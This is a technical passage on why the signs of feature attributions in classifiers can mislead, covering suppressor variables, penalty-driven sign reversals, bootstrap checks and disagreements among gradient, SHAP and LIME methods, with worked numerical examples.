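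Statisticians call x2 a suppressor. Its readings contain no information about the signal, yet its weight is as large as x1's. The minus sign correctly describes the classifier, because raising x2 alone lowers the score, but it does not mean that low readings on the second sensor are typical of the positive class.

To find out how each feature relates to the signal, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the features' covariance matrix, which gives each feature's covariance with the score, and then divide by the score's variance. Suppose the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 4. Then x1 has variance 5, x2 has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. With weights (1, −1), the multiplication gives 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 for x1 and 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0 for x2. The score has variance 1, so the corrected weights are (1, 0).

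The correction can also reverse a sign. Suppose the second sensor also picks up half the signal, so x2 = 0.5 × signal + noise. The weights that recover the signal are now (2, −2), and the corrected values are (1, 0.5). High readings on x2 go with the positive class, but its weight is negative because the classifier uses it mainly to remove noise from x1.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on logistic regression with 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 sensors and 1,000 measurements. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern of where the signal appeared was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with the lasso and 0.76 with ridge. The correction raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three. Each of the uncorrected fits also had large, mostly negative weights in a corner of the sensor grid with no signal. These weights recurred so reliably that they would have passed a significance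 test.

The simulations suited the correction because they had plentiful data and followed the linear model it assumes. Simply computing the covariance of each sensor with the class label worked equally well. For ordinary least squares, these covariances are proportional to the corrected weights.

The weight is the right number for explaining a classifier's decision, while the corrected value describes how the feature differs between classes. If a lender's model has a weight of −1 on x2, raising an applicant's x2 by one unit lowers the logit by one, but the corrected value of 0 doesn't show this. A feature with zero weight can also get a large corrected value. If b always equals a and has zero weight, both get the same corrected value, much as conditional SHAP splits the credit between them.

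### Repeated fits and the choice of penalty

Bensmail (2025), in *EvoXplain*, tested how much the explanation of a logistic regression changes when the model is repeatedly refitted. The study used two datasets, one of 569 breast tumours and one, COMPAS, of about 7,200 criminal defendants, for whom the model predicted reoffending. For each of ten train-test splits, Bensmail ran 1,000 ridge-penalised fits and grouped them by their features' mean absolute SHAP values.

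When the penalty was fixed, all 1,000 fits in every split gave practically the same explanation, as strict convexity implies. When Bensmail varied C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, between 0.01 and 100, the fits in every split fell into two groups with almost the same average accuracy. The abstract of the December 2025 version attributes the groups to "repeated training on the same data split" and says that differences in settings do not explain them. The fixed-penalty runs suggest otherwise, because repeating the training made practically no difference until C also varied.

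The evidence for two distinct kinds of explanation is weaker. *EvoXplain* describes subtracting the average explanation from each fit's explanation and rescaling the difference to length one. If explanations change gradually with C, this step moves those on opposite sides of the average far apart, however small the original difference, so a smooth path could look like two groups. Each group also spans nearly the whole range of C, which is puzzling. On a fixed training set, a converged fit has one set of weights for each C, and these change continuously with C, so two well-separated groups should divide the range between them. A mix-up in the records or incomplete convergence would explain the overlap better than two competing mechanisms.

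Equally accurate models can differ in ways that matter to the people they classify. In one split, Bensmail compared a typical model from each group, and their predicted probabilities differed by more than 0.1 for 76 of about 170 test tumours. For one malignant tumour, the probabilities were 0.72 and 0.04.

A later version of the paper examines C directly, using gene-expression data. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the explanations from a range of penalties and reported the top 50 genes. Twelve genes that were prominent only under weak penalties appeared in no reports when the range was centred on C = 0.01, but each appeared in roughly 40% to 100% of reports when it was centred on C = 10. Average accuracy differed by 0.06 percentage points between the two ranges. These results used LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, but the reported genes also changed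 with the range when Bensmail used SHAP.

Both versions rank features mainly by size, and the 2025 experiments discarded signs, so they don't show how often a change of penalty reverses a weight. A reversal is possible even in a linear regression with two features that have a correlation of 0.95 and true weights of 1 and −0.5. Suppose the regression minimises half the mean squared error plus half the penalty times the sum of squared weights. With unlimited data, the second weight is −0.13 at a penalty of 0.05 and +0.08 at a penalty of 0.2. Ridge shrinks the difference between the weights of two highly correlated features much faster than their sum, so it can reverse the sign of the weaker weight. Logistic regression has no such exact formula, but the same effect occurs there.

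Analysts can check a weight's sign by refitting the model at several penalty strengths that give nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. If the sign changes across these refits, it depends on a setting that the data barely constrain.

### A bootstrap check of the sign

The usual formula for standard errors doesn't apply to penalised fits. The bootstrap is a more general way to measure sampling error, and it simulates new samples by resampling the existing one.

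1. Draw as many rows from the training data as it contains, with replacement. If one person supplied several rows, draw whole people instead.
2. Repeat the entire fitting procedure on the new sample, including standardising the features and choosing the penalty, and run the solver until it converges.
3. Record whether each weight is positive, negative or exactly zero.
4. Do this 1,000 times, and calculate how often each weight has the same sign as in the original fit.

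For a fitted weight of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.64, the result would be about 78%. That is a clear warning, and if the feature has a close correlate, the next step is to add up the two weights in each resample and see whether the sign of the sum is steadier. (The features should be on the same scale for this.)

A high frequency is harder to interpret because it isn't the probability that the sign is correct. Each resample is drawn from the same original data, so any sampling error in that data carries over. If the original estimate had been one standard error higher, at 1.14, the frequency would have been 96%, even with the same true weight. Among 10,000 features with no effect, about 1,000 would reach 95% in one direction or the other, and about 20 would reach 99.9%. Anyone screening thousands of weights therefore needs a much stricter threshold than someone checking a single weight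 chosen in advance.

Sign frequency can be misleading for rare features. Suppose a word occurs in only one training review, which is positive. About 37% of resamples leave that review out, and a ridge fit then gives the word a weight of zero. In the rest, the weight is positive because no negative review contains the word. If the analyst ignores the zeros, the sign frequency is 100%, even though only one review supports it. Reporting each feature's sign frequency alongside the number of examples that contain the feature makes this obvious.

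The bootstrap also can't detect an error that every resample repeats. In large samples, the irrelevant feature that the lasso picks up in the 0.6 example gets a plus sign almost every time, and so does the weight that the ridge penalty pushes from −0.5 to +0.08. Refitting with weaker penalties can expose the ridge error. It helps less with the lasso error, because the false weight shrinks with the penalty but doesn't reach zero while any penalty remains. If there are enough examples to refit without a penalty, the estimate for that feature is near zero and comes with a standard error to judge it by. A suppressor's minus sign passes all these checks because its true weight is negative. Comparing that sign with the sign of the feature's covariance with the class shows whether it also matches the direction of their association in the data.

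## Computing attributions for a nonlinear classifier

A nonlinear classifier has no fixed weight for each feature, so analysts must compute its attributions separately for each input. Six common methods are the local slope, gradient times input, single-feature removal, integrated gradients, SHAP values and LIME. Methods that compute contributions from the same baseline give the same attributions for a linear logit, but their attributions for a nonlinear one can differ even in sign.

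We can show this by hand with the logit a + b − 3ab from the introduction. At the input a = 1, b = 0.5, the term a adds 1, the term b adds 0.5 and the interaction −3ab subtracts 1.5, so the logit is 0. It is also 0 at the baseline a = 0, b = 0. The methods differ mainly in how they divide the −1.5 between the two features.

In the formulas below, f is the classifier's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the values of feature i in x and x′.

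### Slopes and removal

The local slope of feature i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x. For a neural network, one forward pass and one backward pass give the slopes of all the features, so finding the slopes for 150,000 pixel values takes little more computation than a single prediction. In the example, the slope in a is 1 − 3b = −0.5 and the slope in b is 1 − 3a = −2. The method is useless for decision trees because their output changes in flat steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

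Neural networks can have flat regions too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes a tiny network with one feature, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x accounts for the whole output.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's distance from its baseline:

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Multiplying the slope by the difference between xᵢ and its baseline takes the same computation as the slope alone, and the result is also zero in flat regions. In the example, this gives −0.5 for a and −2 × 0.5 = −1 for b. The usual formula multiplies the slope by xᵢ alone, which is equivalent to using a baseline of zero.

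Single-feature removal resets one feature to its baseline value and records the change:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by xᵢ′).

Removal takes one run of the classifier on the original input and one more for each feature, and it needs no gradients. Resetting a moves the logit from 0 to 0.5, so the effect of a is −0.5. Resetting b moves it from 0 to 1, so the effect of b is −1. These effects match gradient times input because the logit is linear in each feature when the other is fixed. The two methods differ in the flat-region example, where removal gives x an effect of 1 and gradient times input gives 0.

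### Integrated gradients and SHAP values

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline:

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In practice, software averages the slope at several points on the line. In the example, a = t and b = 0.5t on that line, so the slope in a is 1 − 1.5t. It falls from 1 to −0.5 and averages 0.25, so the contribution of a is 1 × 0.25 = +0.25. The slope in b falls from 1 to −2 and averages −0.5, so the contribution of b is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25.

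*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. Using too few can give an attribution the wrong sign. If the software uses the slope at the end of each step, the attribution for a is −0.5 with one step, −0.125 with two and +0.21 with twenty. The analyst can check the approximation by adding up the attributions, because exact integrated gradients sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is 0 here. With two steps the attributions sum to −0.75, so more steps are needed.

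SHAP values average over all orders of adding the features, and their formula groups together the orders that have the same features before i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. With a single baseline, v(S) is the output when the features in S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

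In the example, the SHAP value of a is the +0.25 from the introduction. Adding b changes the output by +0.5 or −1, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.25.

An exact calculation for d features needs the classifier's output for every set of features, which takes 2^d runs, or about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Tree ensembles are an exception. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes TreeSHAP, an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth.

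Integrated gradients and SHAP agree here because the only interaction is a simple product, which both split equally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a case where they disagree. The output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first feature is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the full contribution of 1. SHAP gives each feature 0.5 because the output rises only once both have changed, and each is equally likely to change last.

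Integrated gradients and SHAP can give the same feature attributions with opposite signs. Suppose the logit is 0.4a − ab², the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The integrated gradients attribution for a is the average of 0.4 − t² as t goes from 0 to 1, which is about +0.07. The SHAP attribution for a is the average of its effect when b = 0, which is +0.4, and its effect when b = 1, which is −0.6, so it is −0.1.

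### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. For a text classifier, the method builds its local linear model as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of its words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ is the width.
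4. Choose a limited number of words with the lasso, then fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the probability from which of those words are present.

LIME uses the regression coefficients as the attributions. For images, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words. LIME runs the classifier once per copy. Ribeiro and colleagues took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies, and about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of an image network.

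The width controls how much weight LIME gives to copies that differ a lot from the original. For the logit a + b − 3ab, suppose LIME samples all four combinations of keeping and resetting the two features equally often. With a very narrow width, the copy with both features reset gets almost no weight, so the coefficients approach the single-feature removal effects and the coefficient of a is negative. That coefficient becomes positive with a very wide width, because all the copies are weighted equally and the coefficients approach the SHAP values. The coefficient of b is negative at every width.

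*OptiLIME* (2020) found that narrowing LIME's kernel improves the fit near the input but makes the coefficients vary more between runs. In *s-LIME* (2022), a kernel width of 0.1 gave every feature an attribution of zero for a random forest trained on wine data.

Sources disagree about the default width. *s-LIME* gives it as 0.75 for tables of numbers, while *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) gives it as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. For 100 features, the first is 0.75 and the second is 7.5. Anyone publishing LIME attributions should state the width, because "default settings" is ambiguous.

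### Why the sign of a differs

| Method | Cost for d features | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local slope | one forward and one backward pass | −0.5 | −2 | not meaningful |
| Gradient times input | one forward and one backward pass | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Single-feature removal | d + 1 runs | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calls | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| SHAP values, exact | 2^d runs | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
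| LIME | one run per copy, often thousands | either sign, depending on the width | negative | depends on the width |

These results are all correct, but they differ because the methods handle the interaction between a and b differently. On their own, a adds 1 to the logit and b adds 0.5, while their interaction subtracts 1.5. Removing a undoes both its own effect and the whole interaction, so its removal effect is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Removing b also undoes the whole interaction, so its removal effect is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The two removal effects count the interaction twice and add up to −1.5, although the logit is the same with both features as with neither. Integrated gradients and SHAP subtract half the interaction from each feature, so the attribution is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 for a and 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 for b.

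The negative sign is right for predicting what would happen if a changed and b stayed at 0.5. The positive sign is right for dividing up the total change from the baseline, where both features are zero, if one accepts splitting interactions equally.

The signs can differ only because the effect of a reverses as b grows. If the classifier is monotone in a and the input's value of a is above its baseline value, then the slope, the removal effect, integrated gradients and the SHAP value can't have opposite signs, although some may be zero.

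### Choosing a baseline

The sign of one feature's contribution can depend on the baseline value of another feature. In the example, if the baseline of a stays at 0 and the baseline of b is b′, both integrated gradients and SHAP give a a contribution of

0.25 − 1.5b′.

This is +0.25 when b′ = 0 and −0.5 when b′ = 0.5, and it changes sign at b′ = 1/6. An analyst who checks only whether the baseline of a is sensible would miss the sign change.

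Gradient times input, removal, integrated gradients and single-baseline SHAP always assign a contribution of zero to a feature that equals its baseline value. With an all-black image as the baseline, a classifier could recognise pandas by their black patches, and the pixels in those patches would still get contributions of zero. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. Those baselines can cause a similar problem. For example, blurring barely changes a clear sky, so the sky's pixels get very small contributions with a blurred baseline.

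*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a neutral baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. This advice is for models with outputs between 0 and 1. In a classifier with many classes, a probability near zero can mean that the baseline contains no evidence for the class, but in a binary classifier it means that the model gives the other class a probability near one. A neutral baseline for a binary classifier has a probability near 50%, which is equivalent to a logit near zero.

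When no single baseline is convincing, analysts can use expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many background rows, just as interventional SHAP averages its contributions over them. The contributions then add up to the difference between the output and the average output over those rows. This multiplies the computation, but software can reduce it by taking the gradient at only one random point on the line between each baseline and the input.

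Averaging a feature's contribution over baselines can hide the fact that its sign varies. Suppose a is 0 in every baseline row, while b is 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the other half. The contribution of a is +0.25 against half the rows and −0.5 against the rest, so the average is −0.125. Reporting the share of baselines that give each sign would show this variation.

### Sampling for SHAP

With more than about 20 features, software usually has to estimate SHAP values from a sample. One way is to draw random orders of the features. For each order, the software starts at the baseline, switches the features to their input values one at a time and records every change in the output. With 500 features and 1,000 orders, this takes about 500,000 runs of the classifier. Repeating this for each of 100 background rows would take about 50 million runs, so a faster approach is to draw one random row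 for each order.

Small samples can give the wrong sign. In the running example, each random order gives feature a either +1 or −0.5, with equal probability. The average of 10 independently drawn orders is negative about 17% of the time, even though the true value is +0.25. With 100 orders, the probability is below 0.1%.

Drawing orders in pairs, each with its reverse, often makes the estimates more accurate, because a feature that comes early in one order comes late in the other and the errors partly cancel. If features interact only in pairs and the baseline is fixed, a single order and its reverse give the exact SHAP values. The example has only these two orders.

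Kernel SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, estimates all the values together with a regression much like LIME's. It switches random sets of features to their baseline values and gives a set with k features still at their input values the weight

(d − 1)/[C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. This favours sets with nearly all or nearly none of the features switched. With these weights and every possible set, the regression returns the exact SHAP values. The paper reports that, with a sample of sets, Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs than drawing random orders for similar accuracy.

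Checking that the attributions add up to the full difference in output works for integrated gradients, but it can't detect sampling error here. The changes in any single order always add up to that difference, however unrepresentative the order is. Kernel SHAP's estimates also add up by construction, because it gives infinite weight to the baseline and the full input. Analysts can measure the sampling error by repeating the estimate with several random seeds. For the random orders above, the standard error of the estimate for a is 0.75 divided by the square root of the number of orders. Analysts shouldn't call an estimate positive or negative if it is within two or three standard errors of zero.

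### Choosing the output

Analysts also have to choose which output to explain, and the usual defaults differ. Ribeiro and colleagues explained probabilities with LIME, while Sarpong and Commey define attributions for the logit. With three or more classes, a feature's attribution can be positive for one of these outputs and negative for the other.

A classifier with several classes usually computes one logit per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose there are three classes and all the logits are 0, so each class has a probability of 0.33. Adding a feature raises the logits to 1, 3 and 0. The probability of class 1 is now e¹/(e¹ + e³ + e⁰) = 2.72/23.80, or 0.11. The feature contributed +1 to the logit of class 1 but −0.22 to its probability, because it raised the logit of class 2 by more.

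Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor. They were looking for reasons why a popular test, which removes features and retrains the model, gave poor marks to respected attribution methods. Let ξ be the feature's contribution to the logit of the class in question. The feature is a weak positive contributor if

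1 < e^ξ < E,

where E is the average of the same exponential over the other classes. The average weights each class by its probability without the feature. The theorem states that a weak positive contributor always has a negative contribution to the probability of the class.

To prove this, suppose the class has probability p without the feature. Adding the feature multiplies p by e^ξ and the other classes' combined share, 1 − p, by E. Softmax then rescales the two parts to add up to 1, so the probability of the class falls if E is larger than e^ξ. In the example, e^ξ is 2.72 and E is (20.09 + 1)/2, or 10.54.

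Whether the sign reverses depends on the rest of the input. Suppose class 2 starts with a logit of −6 instead of 0, so its starting probability is close to 0. The same feature, with the same three logit contributions, now raises the probability of class 1 from 0.50 to 0.72.

The sign of a feature's contribution to a single class's logit is also partly arbitrary, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A second network could subtract 2 from all three logits whenever the feature is present, which would make the feature's contributions −1, +1 and −2. The contribution to class 1 would change sign, but both networks would make the same predictions for every input.

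The difference between two logits avoids this problem because any shift common to both cancels out. This difference equals the log-odds of one class against the other. In the example, the feature contributes 1 − 3 = −2 to the log-odds of class 1 against class 2 and 1 − 0 = +1 to the log-odds of class 1 against class 3, in both networks. The difference is useful for explaining, for example, why a model chose one diagnosis over another. The corresponding output for one class against all the others together is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that class.

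The reversal cannot happen in logistic regression with two classes. The model has only one logit and the sigmoid function is always increasing, so any step that raises the logit also raises the probability. Some neural networks with two classes compute two logits, and a class's probability then depends on the difference between them. A feature could still raise one class's logit by 1 and the other's by 3, which would lower the first class's probability.

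For a nonlinear binary classifier, slopes and removal effects have the same sign whether they are computed on the logit or the probability, but averages such as SHAP values may not. One example is the logit −4 + a + 4b − 1.5ab, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Adding a first raises the logit from −4 to −3 and the probability from 1.8% to 4.7%. Adding a after b lowers the logit from 0 to −0.5 and the probability from 50% to 37.8%. The SHAP value of a is the average of these two changes, which is +0.25 for the logit and −4.7 percentage points for the probability. The signs differ because the sigmoid shrinks the rise much more than the fall.

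### What completeness guarantees

An attribution method has completeness if its contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′). Integrated gradients and single-baseline SHAP have this property, but gradient times input and removal generally do not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Completeness does give contributions a unit, so +0.25 means a quarter of a logit. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, a complete method that gives zero to unchanged features attributes the whole difference in output to the changed feature.

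When several features change, completeness fixes only the sum of their attributions. In the running example the sum is 0, so attributions of +0.25 for a and −0.25 for b satisfy completeness. So do −0.5 and +0.5, which result from adding b before a, and +1 and −1, which result from adding a first. Completeness therefore allows a's attribution to have either sign, and the rule for dividing the interaction determines which.

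Even with one feature, the contribution from a complete method may not show how a small change in that feature affects the output. For example, the outputs x and 4x − 3x² are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method gives x a contribution of +1 for the change from 0 to 1. But at x = 1 the first has a slope of +1 and the second has a slope of −2, so raising x slightly increases the first output and decreases the second.

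In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a much more general result, which covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves.

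The theorem shows what can happen within a flexible class of models, so it doesn't give an error rate for any particular trained network. It also doesn't apply to logistic regression, where the sign of the contribution and the direction of the change from the baseline together determine the sign of the weight. The theorem concerns whether the output of a single method is enough to infer the model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, which is a different claim.

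Bilodeau and colleagues suggest instead defining the question precisely, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the running example, someone who wants to know the effect of raising a from 1 to 1.1 can run the classifier at a = 1.1, b = 0.5. The logit falls from 0 to −0.05. This takes one extra run, and the answer doesn't depend on a baseline or a rule for dividing interactions.

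## Measuring sign consistency across inputs and across methods

An analyst needs to know whether a feature has a single direction of effect before counting how often its attribution is positive. A feature always has a single direction in logistic regression, but in a nonlinear classifier the direction can change with the feature's own value or the values of other features.

### Whether a feature has one sign

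Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, define when the sign of an attribution is correct. If a feature's score is positive, raising the feature must raise the probability of the class, and lowering it must lower that probability. If the score is negative, the reverse must hold. An attribution method is locally qualitatively faithful if, at every input, its signs are correct for small enough changes, and globally qualitatively faithful if they are correct for changes of any size.

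Neither definition restricts scores of zero, so a method that gives every feature a zero satisfies both. Potyka and colleagues therefore add a strong version of each, in which a score of zero means changing the feature has no effect.

Their main example is an anomaly detector with the output sigmoid(x²), where x is how far a measurement is from normal. At x = −0.5 the probability of an anomaly is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the probability to 0.50, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73, so neither sign is right for both changes. A negative sign is right for changes smaller than 1, but at x = −0.1 it is right only for changes smaller than 0.2. At x = 0 neither sign is right, because any change raises the probability. Potyka and colleagues expect similar patterns in real data. For example, both low and high blood pressure can raise a predicted health risk, and demand for housing can rise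 and fall several times as latitude increases.

For a differentiable classifier, the sign of a nonzero slope is always locally faithful, and no locally faithful method can give the opposite sign. The slope is the limit of the change in output divided by the change in the feature. If a positive score is locally faithful, this ratio is positive for all small changes, so its limit can't be negative.

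The limit can be zero, though. With the logit x³, raising x always raises the logit, so a positive score would be correct at x = 0, but the slope there is zero and has no sign. This example contradicts Potyka and colleagues' further claim that the slope is strongly faithful for every strictly monotone classifier. If a classifier is monotone in a feature, a nonzero slope has the right sign for changes of any size.

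The logit a + b − 3ab is a counterexample to Potyka and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the anomaly detector, that no method can be globally faithful for a non-monotone classifier. When b is fixed, the logit is a straight line in a, so the sign of the slope is right for a change in a of any size. The slope is therefore globally faithful here, even though it is positive at b = 0 and negative at b = 1. But a non-monotone classifier can't have one sign for the feature that is right for every input.

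The difference matters when a classifier's decisions are explained to people. In the anomaly detector, the sign can mislead someone who makes a large change to x. In a + b − 3ab, a person can rely on the sign computed for them, but it may be wrong for someone else.

An analyst can look for both problems by taking a sample of inputs, moving one feature across its realistic range in each and recording the output. With 500 inputs and 20 values of the feature, this takes 10,000 runs of the classifier per feature. If increasing the feature makes the output both rise and fall for a single input, the sign depends on the feature's own value. If the output rises for some inputs and falls for others, the sign depends on other features. A reversal proves that the classifier isn't monotone in that feature, but finding none doesn't prove that it is, because the sample may have missed the inputs where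 the direction changes.

### Counting signs across inputs

Sign consistency across inputs is the fraction of inputs on which a feature's attribution has its majority sign. If n₊ inputs have a positive attribution and n₋ have a negative one, and none are zero, it equals

max(n₊, n₋)/(n₊ + n₋).

Xie and Al-Moubayed use this fraction to check how well a feature's average SHAP value represents individual examples.

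The lowest possible score is 0.5, so 0.6 is close to the bottom of the scale. In small samples, the score tends to be above 0.5 by chance. If each sign is equally likely, the expected score is 0.62 with 10 inputs and 0.54 with 100.

Measuring sign consistency requires a rule for counting zeros. Suppose a feature's attribution is positive on 100 inputs, negative on 20 and zero on 880. Leaving out the zeros gives a sign consistency of 100/120, or 0.83. Dividing by all 1,000 inputs gives 0.10, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.5, and treating zero as a third sign gives 0.88, with zero as the majority. It is clearest to report all three shares, which here are 10% positive, 2% negative and 88% zero.

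The count also does not reflect the size of the attributions. If a feature contributes +0.01 on 60% of inputs and −2 on the other 40%, its majority sign is positive, but nearly all of its influence is negative. Reporting the average positive and average negative attribution alongside the count shows this imbalance.

The most serious mistake is to compare the sign consistency of slopes with that of contributions. Suppose the logit is 2x, x is symmetric around zero and the baseline is zero. The slope is +2 for every input, so its sign consistency is 1.0. The contribution is 2x, which is positive for half the inputs and negative for the other half, so its sign consistency is 0.5. If the logit is x² instead, the slope's sign consistency is 0.5 and the contribution's is 1.0.

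| Logit | Slope | Sign consistency of the slope | Contribution | Sign consistency of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2 | 1.0 | 2x | 0.5 |
| x² | 2x | 0.5 | x² | 1.0 |

The sign consistency of a logistic regression might be 1.0 when measured on its slope but 0.5 when measured on its SHAP values. A neural network whose SHAP values score 0.5 is therefore not necessarily more erratic than a logistic regression whose slope scores 1.0, because the difference may come from the attribution method.

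In a linear classifier, the sign consistency of a feature's contribution depends only on how the feature is distributed around its baseline, as long as its weight is nonzero. For Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear probe, the measure therefore describes the features' distributions rather than the probe.

An analyst can recover a direction from a contribution by reversing the contribution's sign whenever the feature is below its baseline. This gives a plus sign for every input with the logit 2x and for half of the inputs with x², matching the signs of the slopes. With a background set, the analyst should compute the contribution and its direction separately for each row, because a feature can be above one row's value and below another's.

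Even after this correction, the two kinds of attribution can differ in sign when features interact. Suppose the logit is a + b − 3ab, the baseline is (0, 0), and a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The slope in a is 1 − 3b, which is negative for two thirds of inputs. The SHAP value of a is a(1 − 1.5b), which is positive for two thirds of inputs. Both have a sign consistency of 0.67 but opposite majority signs, so the consistency score alone would not show the disagreement.

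Low sign consistency for slopes is often a reason to split the inputs. In this example, increasing a raises the score when b is below 1/3 and lowers it when b is above 1/3, so each group has a sign consistency of 1.0. Reporting this split is more useful than reporting a single sign or the overall sign consistency of 0.67. With many features, some split will look good by chance, so the analyst should choose the split on one set of inputs and check it on another.

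*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang et al., 2026) tests whether the features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models' internal activations have consistent effects across contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same active feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's logits. Few features had a consistent effect along a single direction. Features tied to fixed information, such as a factual attribute, had more orderly effects than features tied to operations that depend on the context.

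This test is stricter than counting signs, because it measures the effect of removing a feature as the changes to all the model's output logits. A feature could always favour "good" over "bad" while changing other words' logits in different ways each time. So the result is evidence that single-direction features are uncommon, but it doesn't measure how often the sign reverses for any one output.

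### Nearby inputs

A sign count can include very different inputs, but researchers also measure whether attributions change between inputs that are nearly the same. One common measure, usually called sensitivity, considers all training examples that lie within a small distance of an input and have the same predicted class. It is the largest distance between the input's attribution vector and that of any of these examples.

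The distance between two lists of attributions is a poor guide to whether any signs have changed. For example, the function a + b − 3ab has slope 1 − 3b with respect to a and 1 − 3a with respect to b. At a = 1 and b = 0.32, these slopes are +0.04 and −2. Raising b to 0.35 changes them to −0.05 and −2, a distance of 0.09, and reverses the sign for a. Raising a to 1.1 with b still at 0.32 changes them to +0.04 and −2.3, a distance of 0.30, but both signs stay the same.

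Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, raise the more basic objection that two inputs can look alike to a person while the classifier treats them very differently, in which case their attributions should differ. In one demonstration, they added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of an image, and the classifier misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. Penalising an attribution method for changing between such copies blames the method for a weakness in the classifier. Potyka and colleagues likewise argue that explanations should be stable only where the model is stable.

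Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two inputs as similar only if the inputs are close and their logits for the predicted class are close. Their measure is the average distance between an input's attributions and those of inputs similar to it. To find similar inputs, they trained a separate image generator for each original image.

Tests of the new measure used handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained classifier for each. On the photographs, where the classifiers were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate, the older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained classifier but fourth for the badly trained one. The new measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both classifiers.

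A stable ranking isn't necessarily a correct one. A method that gave every image the same attributions would always come first. The measure also depends on the scale of the attributions, because multiplying them all by 0.5 halves every distance. SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, had the second-best score for stability but the worst for fidelity, the correlation between the attributions of sets of pixels and the drop in the logit when those pixels are removed. (That comparison is a little unfair to SmoothGrad, since removing pixels measures something closer to contributions than to slopes.)

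The requirement of similar logits was also loose. Kiourti and colleagues allowed a difference of 5, which in a two-class model with a single logit would multiply or divide the odds by about 150. The generator's loss, as printed, is zero only when the logit has fallen by at least 5, so it pushes the images towards the limit or beyond it instead of keeping them within it.

The classifier can behave differently on two inputs even when a tight limit keeps their logits close. At a = 0.5, the logit a + b − 3ab is 0.340 when b = 0.32 and 0.325 when b = 0.35, but its slope in a is positive at the first point and negative at the second. A measure that compares inputs with similar logits would count this change of sign against the slope, although the slope is exactly right at both points.

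A more direct check of signs is to draw many versions of the input within its measurement error and report the share in which each attribution keeps its sign. If b is measured as 0.32 with a standard error of 0.02, about 25% of the versions have b above 1/3, so the slope in a is positive in about 75% of them. An explanation could then include the caveat that the direction of a's effect is uncertain for this person. When attributions are estimated by sampling, as in Kernel SHAP or LIME, some of the sign changes may be due to sampling error.

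### Measuring agreement between methods

Another common check is to explain one prediction with several methods and compare the signs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, 21 had often seen the methods disagree, and 19 counted a difference in sign as a disagreement. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all thought that attribution sizes were not comparable across methods.

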